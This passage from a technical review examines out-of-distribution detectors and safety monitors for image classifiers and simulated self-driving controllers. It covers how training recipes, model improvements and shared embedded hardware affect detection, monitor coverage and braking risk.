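To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipe. Fifteen used adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and 22 used various ways of altering or mixing the training images. Seven learned features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, which compare images with one another. Ten used modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. The other two were the original ResNet-50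 and a network with random, frozen filters. None of the recipes was meant to help OOD detection.

The team ran 21 detectors on every network, including the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, ReAct, ASH and SCALE. They retuned any adjustable detector settings for each network, since the usual settings suit ordinary training. The eight OOD test sets ranged from classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

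Average detection first rose with accuracy and then fell. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, where 1 means that the two always rise together, was 0.38 up to the original network's accuracy of 76.2% and −0.08 above it. Across all the networks it was 0.04, so looking for a single trend would have missed this change.

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the results for each recipe. The AUROC below is the average over all 21 detectors and all eight OOD sets:

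| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest version | 54.6% | 0.706 |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 0.891 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 |

AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image, so the label stays the same. MixUp blends two different images and their labels, so a picture might be labelled 60% cat and 40% lorry. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and divides the label in proportion. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques, including label smoothing, which trains the network to predict with slightly less than full confidence. The timm recipes come from a widely used library of image models.

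Of the 26 networks that were more accurate than the original, 24 had a lower average AUROC. The other two, trained with AugMix and a similar method, AutoAugment, each had an average AUROC less than 0.01 higher than the original's. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, added nearly five percentage points of accuracy but had almost the worst detection, close to that of a network that misclassifies 45% of familiar images.

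Whether a more accurate model harms detection depends on how the training recipe gains that accuracy. AugMix and MixUp reached almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROC differed by 0.056. The difference was 0.09 between timm A1 and timm A1h, whose accuracies were 80.14% and 80.15%. RegMixup, which adds MixUp to ordinary training as a regulariser, reached 76.7% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.881, so a small change in how developers use a technique may avoid much of the harm to detection.

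The rising part of the curve needs the same caution because most of the networks there had undergone adversarial training, and stronger adversarial training reduced both accuracy and detection. Detection declined less when low accuracy had another cause. A network trained on images with altered textures reached only 60.2% accuracy but had an AUROC of 0.847, higher than MixUp's.

Longer training can also help or hurt detection. With MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, extending training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 0.841 to 0.856. With PixMix, another way of mixing images, going from 90 to 180 passes raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered AUROC from 0.881 to 0.873.

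### How a recipe hides unfamiliar inputs

Krumpl and colleagues examined four of the networks to find out why detection got worse. The features in the layer before the output became steadily more compressed from the original training recipe to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, varying less from image to image and spanning fewer independent directions. In the TorchVision 2 network, the share of feature values close to zero was more than a hundred times higher than in the original.

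The highest class scores also fell within a narrower range. This hurts detection when the gap between the average familiar and OOD scores shrinks proportionally more than their spread. Halving every score would leave the order of the images, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But if both kinds of score are normally distributed, with averages 6 apart and standard deviations of 3, the AUROC is 0.92. If the gap shrinks to 2 and the standard deviations only to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

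The table below shows the effect on two detectors, with iNaturalist photographs as the OOD images. The figures are false positive rates at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better.

| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

On the original network, ReAct has about half the false positive rate of the maximum logit, but it performs worse than the maximum logit on the TorchVision 2 network. ReAct's clipping relies on a particular difference between the activations of familiar and OOD images. Modern training recipes change that difference, so clipping no longer separates the two. A developer who chose ReAct from a benchmark of ordinary networks and then upgraded the classifier could turn a good detector into a poor one without changing the detector's code.

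In an analysis of variance, the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The kind of OOD image explained the most, 34%. Leaving out the OOD images that most resemble ImageNet, which are hard for nearly every detector, raised the share explained by the combination to about a third.

SCALE had the best average rank of all the detectors, but its results varied widely between recipes. GRAM, which uses statistics of how features vary together in several layers, was more stable. Its average result over the 56 networks was only about 1.7% below its result on the original. For networks with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods like GRAM or ones based on distances between features. Otherwise, they advise developers to test detectors on the network they intend to use.

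This advice also makes the averages less important in practice. A system needs only one working detector, so a developer who picks a suitable one could see a much smaller drop than the average fall from 0.891 to 0.743 across the 21 detectors.

The stable detectors have a serious disadvantage in a wrapper that has to stop wrong answers. GRAM had an AUROC of 0.500 at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, which is no better than chance. The distance to the nearest training images reached 0.632, and the highest class probability reached 0.848. GRAM's score hardly depends on whether the classifier is right, which helps to explain its stability but also means that it cannot detect ordinary mistakes. A team that switched to GRAM after upgrading its classifier would need another detector to catch these mistakes.

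A developer cannot replace the tests with a check of the new model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration predicted detection slightly better than accuracy did, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC, but adversarial training accounted for almost all of that correlation.

The main experiments cover one network design and one training dataset. In a smaller check on four vision transformers, higher accuracy again came without better detection, and the detectors that reshape activations again declined most. The OOD images did not include familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as a known object in fog, so the results do not show how the recipes affect alarms on such images. Many of these recipes are meant to help a classifier cope with changes in appearance, which could make the upgrade worthwhile even if new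 classes become harder to detect.

### Predicting which detector will suit a network

The variety of the training data can affect detection, as can the training recipe. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on images from a single domain, as many practical systems are. They found that this training compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. For example, a network that classifies one kind of medical scan may lose the features that distinguish scans from ordinary photographs.

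If the shape of the features determines which detector works, developers might be able to choose a detector by measuring those features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this idea in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* by measuring neural collapse, a pattern, common late in training, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the averages spread evenly apart. The rankings of detectors correlated with these measurements, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for task performance.

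The three training methods in their study differed in how the network learned to express confidence, for instance by accepting a penalty to abstain, and were not meant to raise accuracy. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the rise and fall that Krumpl and colleagues found. Both studies did find that no detector is best for every network.

The two papers can both be right about compression, although they seem to disagree, because they consider different kinds. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite Harun and colleagues, who found that stronger neural collapse helped a network detect OOD inputs but made it worse at classifying them. Krumpl and colleagues found that compressed features made detection harder. Neural collapse concerns the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes, while Krumpl and colleagues measured the spread of all the features together. Tightening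 each class while the classes stay far apart leaves more empty space in which an OOD input can stand out, but shrinking the whole feature space may leave less.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple predictor that uses eight measurements of collapse to produce a shortlist of detectors for a new network, without needing OOD images for that network. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to a different network design, ResNet-18. Using the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available result by 55–80% compared with always using the best single detector.

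That is promising for teams that retrain often, but the figure is optimistic because it is based on the best detector on the predictor's shortlist, which a developer would still have to identify. The transfer test also covered only one pair of convolutional designs, so it doesn't show whether the predictor would work on a network trained with a recipe like TorchVision 2.

### The failures that remain

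A monitor that never reads the primary model's values can also become less effective when the model improves. Call a situation a hazard if the primary model creates it and it would end in a crash without the monitor. Monitor coverage is the share of hazards that the monitor averts. The accident rate of the whole system is then:

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{hazard rate} \times (1 - \text{monitor coverage})$$

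The formula is attractive because it seems to greatly reduce testing. Suppose a car's primary model creates one hazard every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor averts 99.9% of them. The car should then crash once every 10 million kilometres. Confirming that rate directly would take tens of millions of kilometres, but engineers could estimate the hazard rate from a much shorter test and the coverage from a simulator. If they could treat the coverage as a fixed property of the monitor, they would only need to remeasure the hazard rate after each round of training.

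Coverage is not fixed, however, because some hazards are easier to avert than others. In this invented example, the monitor averts 99% of easy hazards and 20% of hard ones. The counts are for the same distance before and after the primary model has more training:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes without the monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
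| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 8.9 |
| After training | 10 | 12 | 22 | 56% | 9.7 |

The primary model alone now causes 22 crashes instead of 100, but the complete system has become slightly more dangerous. A team that still assumed 91% coverage would expect about two crashes, roughly a fifth of the real number.

The system becomes less safe because there are two more hard hazards, not because coverage falls. If the number of hard hazards had stayed at ten, coverage would still have fallen to about 60%, but the system would have had 8.1 crashes, fewer than before. Each additional hard hazard adds 0.8 crashes, as many as the monitor lets through from 80 easy hazards. If training makes no kind of hazard more common, and the monitor remains equally good at averting each kind, the system cannot become less safe.

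Coverage can also rise after training if the training removes errors that the detector usually misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs, the detector caught 95% of errors on OOD inputs but only 5% of errors on familiar ones, and most errors were on familiar inputs. Suppose more training raises the model's accuracy on familiar inputs from 95% to 99% and changes nothing else. The model's errors fall from 5,550 to 1,590, and the share that the detector catches rises from 15% to 39%.

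After the primary model improves, the wrapper rejects 8.5 right answers for each error it removes, up from 6.2, because a false alarm on a familiar input is more likely to discard a right answer. A threshold that was reasonable for the old model may therefore reject too much for the improved one.

### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a better primary model could make a vehicle less safe. They used the CARLA driving simulator and a neural network, the controller, that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving and penalises bad driving. The monitor used no machine learning and had a different sensor, a lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses. The monitor tracked objects between consecutive lidar measurements, estimated their speed relative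 to the car and braked if the car could otherwise not stop in time.

The team saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5. Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, with four random variations for each combination of 150 starting points and four traffic levels. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The team replayed the controller's recorded actions and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. If the car then avoided the collision, they counted it as a success for the monitor. They recorded any earlier alert as a false alarm but did not let it affect the car. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard that caused the crash, which would have made the comparison unfair.

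These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

From C1 to C5, training made the complete vehicle much safer even though coverage fell. The problem appears when C5 is compared with C2. C5 alone crashed 42% less often, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often. The same thing happened at every level of traffic:

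| Traffic | Without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | With the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Averaged over the four levels, the vehicle crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 times with C5. A team that had measured coverage with C2 and reused that measurement for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5, which is 39% too low. Its tests of the controller and its original tests of the monitor would both have been accurate, but it would have tested the monitor with C2 and the controller with C5.

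Such reversals occurred in only six of 40 comparisons, which covered every pair of controllers at every traffic level. In those six, the controller that was safer alone was the less safe of the two with the monitor. Four of the six compared C2 with C5.

The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 200 crashes per controller, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points, and the gap in light traffic is 19 points. The evidence that the vehicle became less safe is weaker. Each controller made 600 trips in light traffic, so the monitor failed to prevent at most 144 crashes with C2, and a count of that size varies by about 8% through chance. The 4% increase in light traffic therefore means little by itself. The 18% increase with more vehicles is more convincing, as is the presence of an increase at all four traffic levels, although these results are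 not fully independent because the four sets of trips used the same routes and the same five controllers.

The cars also drove far worse than any a manufacturer would put on the road. Even C5 crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature controller because it produced enough crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the problem can occur, but do not say how often it does or claim that their figures apply to real cars. All five controllers came from a single training run, and another run might have left different hazards.

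The replay method made the monitor look better than it would on a road, because false alarms could do no harm in replay. The monitor raised a false alarm on roughly 0.4–1% of frames. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.5% means one every 20 seconds on average, and a car that braked for all of them would hardly be usable.

A better controller could also make the vehicle less safe by triggering more false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a skilled controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake. In heavier traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% of frames with C1 to 0.8% with C5. This increase is consistent with their idea, but most of it had already appeared by C2, and the experiment did not test its cause.

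The monitor uses a different sensor from the controller and no machine learning, which is good engineering practice, and it prevented more than half of each controller's crashes. Despite this independence, its coverage varied between controllers, because coverage depends on the hazards that the controller creates. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

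### Training with the monitor switched on

The controller in this experiment was trained without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the monitor's alerts as a training signal would make the controller safer but reduce coverage even further, though the formula shows what the answer depends on.

If developers penalise the controller for every alert, it learns to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises but receives no penalty for the ones that the monitor misses. Hazards that are easy to detect become rare while the hard ones remain, so coverage falls. The vehicle still becomes a little safer, unless the controller learns to avoid the alert without avoiding the danger. For example, if the monitor checks only the lane ahead, the controller might learn to swerve instead of braking, which would increase the number of hazards that are hard to detect.

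Developers could instead let the monitor brake during training and penalise only the crashes that still happen. The controller then learns mostly to avoid hard hazards, because the monitor almost always prevents crashes from easy ones. Coverage stays high, but the controller comes to rely on the monitor.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two approaches. As before, the monitor averts 99% of easy hazards and 20% of hard ones. The last column shows the results if a dirty sensor or another fault disables the monitor for 5% of the distance.

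| Training | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Monitor coverage | Crashes, monitor always working | Crashes, monitor disabled 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 90 | 10 | 91% | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Penalty for every alert | 10 | 10 | 60% | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Monitor brakes, penalty for crashes only | 90 | 6 | 94% | 5.7 | 10.2 |

Letting the monitor brake during training is better if the monitor always works, but penalising alerts is better if it is sometimes disabled, even though coverage is much lower. Developers could also penalise both alerts and crashes, sizing each penalty according to the monitor's reliability.

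The choice also affects availability. A controller that encounters false alarms in training may learn to drive in ways that cause fewer of them, such as leaving more space when passing a parked car. That would reduce needless braking, but the controller might also become too cautious or learn behavior that suits only that monitor. If engineers later replaced the monitor, the controller could cause more false alarms or more hazards that the new monitor misses, even without retraining.

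## Designing the model and the detector for one processor

A detector that doesn't change the primary model's weights can still hurt the model's performance by taking computing time from it. Cars and robots often run all their neural networks on one small graphics processor (GPU), so the model has to wait while the detector processes an image. The system needs each answer before a deadline, because detecting a pedestrian after the car has hit them is no better than not detecting them at all.

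### How two networks delay each other

*GCAPS* (2024), a study of scheduling on boards such as the Nvidia Jetson, explains that separate programs cannot use the GPU on these boards at the same time. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, gives each program a turn.

Waiting for the processor can cause a proportionally longer delay for a short job than for a long one. Suppose the model needs 160 milliseconds and the detector needs 20. If the detector's image arrives just after the model has started, and the detector cannot interrupt it, the detector's answer takes about 180 milliseconds, nine times as long as it would alone. If the detector goes first, the model's answer also takes 180 milliseconds, but that is only an eighth longer than it would take alone.

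*A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack* (2025) reports measurements from a chip designed for safety-critical systems. The chip ran two image-analysis programs at once, one detecting clouds and the other ships. In most arrangements they took 1.05–1.2 times as long as they did alone. When both needed the GPU, the cloud program took more than five times as long because it had to wait for the ship program to release the GPU.

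Shrinking the images can reduce processing time, but a network finds fewer objects in small images. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, trained versions of YOLOv7-tiny, a small object detector, on different image sizes for a toy-sized robot. The 64 × 64 pixel version was the fastest but made no correct detections. They chose 160 × 160 pixels, which took 163.4 milliseconds per image on average.

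The best image size depends on what else the processor has to do. In this invented example, the model has 250 milliseconds to answer, and the detector runs first:

| Image size | Obstacles found, given enough time | On time, model alone | On time, with detector | Found on time, model alone | Found on time, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 100% | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| Medium | 85% | 98% | 80% | 83% | 68% |
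| Large | 92% | 60% | 15% | 55% | 14% |

A team that tested the model alone would choose medium images, but small images are slightly better when the detector is also running. Large images are the worst choice under a deadline in both cases, although they would look best if accuracy were measured without one.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm, like a detection, is useless if it comes too late. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put an OOD detector on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot followed a lane towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. They treated images of a blocked lane as OOD, and an alarm made the robot stop.

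The robot hit the obstacle in five of 40 runs. In every run, before reaching the obstacle, it captured at least one image whose score exceeded the alarm threshold, but in the five collisions the detector finished processing that image only after the impact. An AUROC calculated from the same images would not account for this delay.

The camera took 30 images a second, but the detector processed only 288 images, about seven per run. It always took the newest image and skipped any others that had arrived since the last one it processed. Its processing time also varied. In some of the collisions, the robot had captured the decisive image earlier than in some successful runs. The team suspected the operating system, which did not guarantee when a program would run.

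The 2022 demonstration used a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory, and an operating system better suited to meeting deadlines. The computer ran an OOD detector, YOLOv7-tiny and a lane-following program together. The detector always responded within 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot when the team dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The lane follower also met its deadlines.

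The object detector slowed down the most, with a response time far above the 163.4 milliseconds it needed when running alone. Yuhas and Easwaran think the processor was almost fully busy and the memory full, so the system had to keep moving data in and out of memory. Contention can therefore involve memory as well as processor time. The delay did no harm here because the object detector only drew boxes on a screen, but it could be dangerous in a car that brakes for pedestrians. Even the detector's 800 milliseconds would be long for a car, which travels 22 metres in that time at 100 km/h.

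### Making the detector faster

An obvious remedy is a detector that needs less computation. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) chose the size and format of a detector's input images with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best. They also tried quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits.

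For a detector that looks for unusual motion between frames, the response time fell by 51.2% and the AUROC by 0.7%. For a β-VAE detector, the response time fell by 37.5% and the AUROC by 3.5%. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a set of probability distributions, and a β-VAE is a VAE trained to represent different properties, such as rain and brightness, in different variables. The detector saves time by using only the compressing half of the network.

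Shrinking images can make a detector miss one kind of unfamiliar input but still detect another. With colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, the β-VAE detector had an AUROC of 0.823 for unusual brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than guessing. Shrinking an image this much removes the raindrops but preserves the scene's overall brightness.

*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) combined quantisation with two other methods: removing whole layers and retraining the smaller network, and setting the least important remaining weights to zero. This made the β-VAE detector 38% faster on a Jetson Nano and lowered its AUROC by only 1%. The motion detector became 20% faster on the GPU and 28% faster on the CPU, with an AUROC within 5% of the original.

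Compression made the networks worse at representing images, but often by a similar amount for familiar and OOD images, so the gap between their scores remained. The gap disappeared when the team set about 90% of the weights to zero, because the scores collapsed for both kinds of image. The method also needs examples of OOD images to check each candidate.

Both studies optimised the OOD detector by itself and do not show how to divide the time saved. A team could use that time to give the object detector or the OOD detector larger images, or to process more images per second.

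### A braking system with two triggers

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) chose the settings of an object detector, YOLOv7-tiny, and an OOD detector together. Both networks receive the same camera image. The car brakes if the object detector finds a vehicle or pedestrian or if the OOD detector raises an alarm. In SMIRK, by contrast, an OOD alarm prevents braking.

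The system can fail in two ways:

- Missed braking means that the image contains an obstacle and neither network triggers the brakes.
- Needless braking means that the image contains no obstacle and at least one network triggers the brakes.

The team defined risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity. Missed braking has a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, and needless braking has a severity of 1 because another car may hit the vehicle from behind:

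$$R = 3\,P(\text{missed}) + 1\,P(\text{needless})$$

This is a score per image, and it does not estimate how often a car would crash.

The team calculated the two probabilities with a fault tree, a method that starts with a failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Missed braking requires both networks to fail. The object detector has to fail to detect the obstacle or miss its deadline, and the OOD detector has to classify the image as familiar or miss its own deadline. Needless braking requires a trigger from only one of the networks. An OOD alarm on an image without an obstacle counts as needless even if the image is unfamiliar.

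The calculation assumes that the system stops a late job, discards its work and does not brake in response. It also assumes that a correct decision carries no risk, that the results for one image do not depend on those for the previous image, and that the two networks' results are independent of each other when both finish on time.

With these assumptions, the probabilities are:

$$P(\text{missed}) = P(\text{overlooked})\,P(\text{no alarm}\,|\,\text{on time}) + P(\text{late, obstacle})\,P(\text{no alarm}\,|\,\text{late})$$

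$$P(\text{needless}) = P(\text{false obstacle}) + P(\text{alarm, no obstacle}) - P(\text{both})$$

"On time" and "late" refer to the object detector. The last term avoids counting an image twice when both networks trigger the brakes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 800 contain an obstacle. Running alone, the object detector misses 120 obstacles, detects another 40 late and reports a false obstacle in 20 of the 200 other images. Adding the OOD detector slows the object detector, which then detects 80 obstacles late instead of 40. The OOD detector raises an alarm on 60% of images of every kind.

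| System | Missed braking | Needless braking | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 160 | 20 | 0.480 + 0.020 = 0.500 |
| Slowed object detector, alarms ignored | 200 | 20 | 0.600 + 0.020 = 0.620 |
| Both networks | 80 | 128 | 0.240 + 0.128 = 0.368 |

In the last row, the alarms prevent 120 of the 200 missed brakings. They also stop the car for 108 of the 180 empty images that the object detector had judged correctly. The OOD detector makes the object detector worse, but the risk score of the whole system falls.

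### The search for the best pair

The team had to choose the image size for each network, the type of OOD detector and two alarm thresholds. The OOD detector could be either a β-VAE or a reconstruction detector, an autoencoder like SMIRK's. So that the new pair of networks could replace the old system, the team capped the pair's average GPU utilization at that of the best object detector alone.

Testing one pair of image sizes requires training two networks, so trying every combination would take too long. The team used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the results of untested settings from those already tested:

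1. Divide the possible settings into four regions and test five random settings in each.
2. Train both networks for each setting, measure their timing on the board and try every pair of thresholds. Changing a threshold requires no retraining.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. In each region, test the setting with the largest expected improvement. Give it a very high risk score if it exceeds the cap on GPU use.
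5. Repeat the last three steps until the risk stops falling.

In 75% of trials, the search found the lowest known risk within 30 rounds, faster than a grid search.

The test images came from 100 clips of 500 frames each, which the team recorded in a simulated city in CARLA. The team then drew rain over the clips at ten intensities, from 0 to 90%. They trained the networks only on images with no rain or 10% rain and counted anything heavier as OOD. The timing tests used a Jetson Nano, which ran the two networks one after the other. The OOD detector always ran first because YOLO would otherwise have occupied the GPU for nearly the whole period.

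These are the best settings for different image rates:

| | Object detector alone, 4 images a second | Pair, 4 images a second | Pair, 3 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 250 ms | 250 ms | 333 ms |
| Risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Object detector's image width | 192 pixels | 160 pixels | 384 pixels |
| Object detector's threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| OOD detector's image width | – | 64 pixels | 16 pixels |
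| Share of time GPU is busy | 0.9252 | 0.9232 | 0.6646 |

At five images a second, no pair met the requirements. Every successful search selected the β-VAE detector because the reconstruction detector missed too many deadlines.

At four images a second, the object detector received smaller images once it had to share the GPU, and a lower threshold made it brake more readily. These changes support choosing the settings together, because a team that had fixed the object detector at 192 pixels before designing the OOD detector would have excluded the best pair.

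The result at three images a second is harder to explain, because the lowest risk the search found was higher than at four, even though the pair designed for four would have had a third more time to finish at this rate. Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results "on par" and conclude that accuracy, rather than time, had become the limit. They also note that missed deadlines can prevent some needless braking. The difference may also be due to chance, since the search may miss the best setting and each round of training produces a slightly different network. If so, differences of about 0.06 between pairs may mean little.

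### How much did co-design help?

The paper's main result is a 42.3% reduction in risk, which matches the absolute difference between the two scores (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233). Relative to the original score, the reduction is about 67%, so the 42.3% figure understates the reported improvement.

That improvement is relative to an object detector with no OOD detector. Yuhas and Easwaran do not report the risk for separately tuned detectors, such as the best 192-pixel object detector paired with an OOD detector chosen for its AUROC. Their results therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from co-design and how much comes from adding another way to trigger the brakes. They say that separate design "may not yield such a solution", which is plausible but untested.

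Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking. A car that braked at every image would never miss an obstacle, so its risk score would equal the share of images without one. In the invented example, that score is 0.200, much better than the two networks' 0.368. Such a car can score better because the risk score leaves out the availability cost.

The paper does not say what share of its test images are obstacle-free. The share may be small, since an image counts as containing an obstacle if a vehicle or pedestrian appears anywhere in it, even outside the car's path. If the share is below 21%, always braking would have a lower risk score than the co-designed pair.

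The independence assumption makes this likely. If alarms are independent of the obstacles and of the object detector's results, then the OOD detector might as well trigger the brakes at random. Let $a$ be the share of images on which it raises an alarm, $s$ the share without an obstacle and $R_{model}$ the risk of the slowed object detector if the system ignored the alarms. If alarms are also equally common whether the object detector is on time or late, the risk of the pair is:

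$$R_{pair} = (1-a)\,R_{model} + a\,s$$

The example gives 0.4 × 0.620 + 0.6 × 0.200 = 0.368, as before. The pair's risk is a weighted average of the object detector's risk and the risk of always braking, so it lies between them. If the object detector in the published pair had a risk above 0.2104, always braking must have had a risk below it. The object detector's risk probably was above 0.2104, since the best object detector alone scored 0.6337.

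The benefit would disappear where obstacles are rare. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 images contain an obstacle and all the error rates stay the same. The slowed object detector alone would have a risk of 0.165, and adding random alarms on 60% of images would raise it to 0.606.

The published formulas leave two other possible explanations for the low score. One is a difference in how they count late answers. The formula for the object detector alone counts every late answer as missed braking, even if the road is empty, while the formula for the pair counts a late answer only if an obstacle is present. This difference favours the pair and could explain the whole improvement if the object detector alone was late on empty roads in about 14% of all images, since 0.4233 divided by the severity of 3 is 0.141.

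The printed formula for missed braking also appears to contain an error. It multiplies the probability that the object detector overlooks an obstacle by the difference between the overall probability of no alarm and the probability of no alarm when the object detector is late. These two probabilities should be nearly equal, so overlooked obstacles add almost nothing to the result. With the printed formulas, the example's risk would be 0.236 instead of 0.368. This may be only a misprint, and the team's public code could show which version produced the results. But an error in the calculation itself would fit the paper's observation that missed braking was rare and hardly changed with the settings.

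### Alarms are not random in the rain

The alarms were probably more useful than random braking, because heavy rain makes YOLO overlook more obstacles and the OOD detector is meant to recognise heavy rain. Suppose 20 of 100 images with obstacles show heavy rain. The object detector overlooks 14 obstacles, ten of them in the rainy images. The OOD detector flags 22 images, 18 of them rainy. If the flags were independent of the object detector's misses, the two detectors together would miss 78% of the 14 obstacles, or about 11. If they were independent only within each kind of weather, the detectors would miss about five.

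The assumption can also make the pair look better than it is. If light rain confuses the object detector but does not trigger an alarm, the two networks will fail on the same images more often than the formula predicts. Because both networks process the same test images, developers can avoid the assumption by counting how often each combination of results occurs.

Treating consecutive images as independent can also understate the risk of missing an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle is visible in eight images and the system has a 10% chance of missing it in each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all eight is one in 100 million. If whatever hides the obstacle affects every image equally, the chance is one in ten. Needless alarms would cluster too, so a car might stand still until a rain shower ends. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the independence assumption is unrealistic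 and leave such effects to later work.

The use of artificial rain limits the results. The simulated car drove in dry weather, and the team drew rain on the recorded images afterwards. The car never braked in response to the networks, so the study did not measure collisions. The team also configured the β-VAE detector to use the variable that responded most to rain. The results therefore do not show how the detector would respond to an unfamiliar object or to real rain on a lens.

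Eight of the ten rain levels counted as OOD. If the test set had the same mixture, even a perfect OOD detector would have braked on 80% of the empty images. A city with less rain would have fewer needless alarms but also fewer obstacles for the OOD detector to catch, so the best settings could differ. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that their risk estimate is valid only if the test data match the conditions the car will meet.

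### Sharing the model's work

Direct evidence for tuning a separate OOD detector and a primary model together on one processor comes from very few systems. The 2023 study used one object-detection model, one board and one kind of OOD input. Other work reduces competition for the processor by using a built-in OOD detector, which reuses the primary model's calculations.

In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) designed a detector for microcontrollers, tiny computers that hold models of only a few kilobytes. They attach several small output layers to the end of the network. During training, each layer learns from a temporary output attached at a different depth, so that the final outputs differ. They remove the temporary outputs after training. The system runs the main network once and averages the remaining outputs, and low confidence in the average signals a possible problem.

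QUTE's models were 59% smaller than those of the closest earlier method and took on average 31% less time per input on a microcontroller. QUTE was about as good as earlier methods at detecting OOD inputs and better at estimating uncertainty on corrupted images of familiar classes. But it removes the network's original output layer, so it can change the model's answers. It also doesn't keep the model and the detector separate, which makes it harder to claim in certification that they fail independently.

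Hardware limits do not always make monitoring harder. Ghanathe and Wilton compared four sizes of one network on CIFAR-10. The largest classified 89% of clean images and 25% of corrupted ones correctly, compared with 87% and 27% for the next largest. On corrupted images, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.43 for the largest network and 0.25 for the next largest. A team that chose the smaller of these two networks to save memory would lose little accuracy on clean images and get more useful confidence values.

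*SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time a built-in detector adds to a system that classifies network packets as harmless or malicious. The detector, a normalising flow, estimates how common a packet's internal features were in the training data. It can start only after the classifier has computed those features, so its running time adds to the classifier's.

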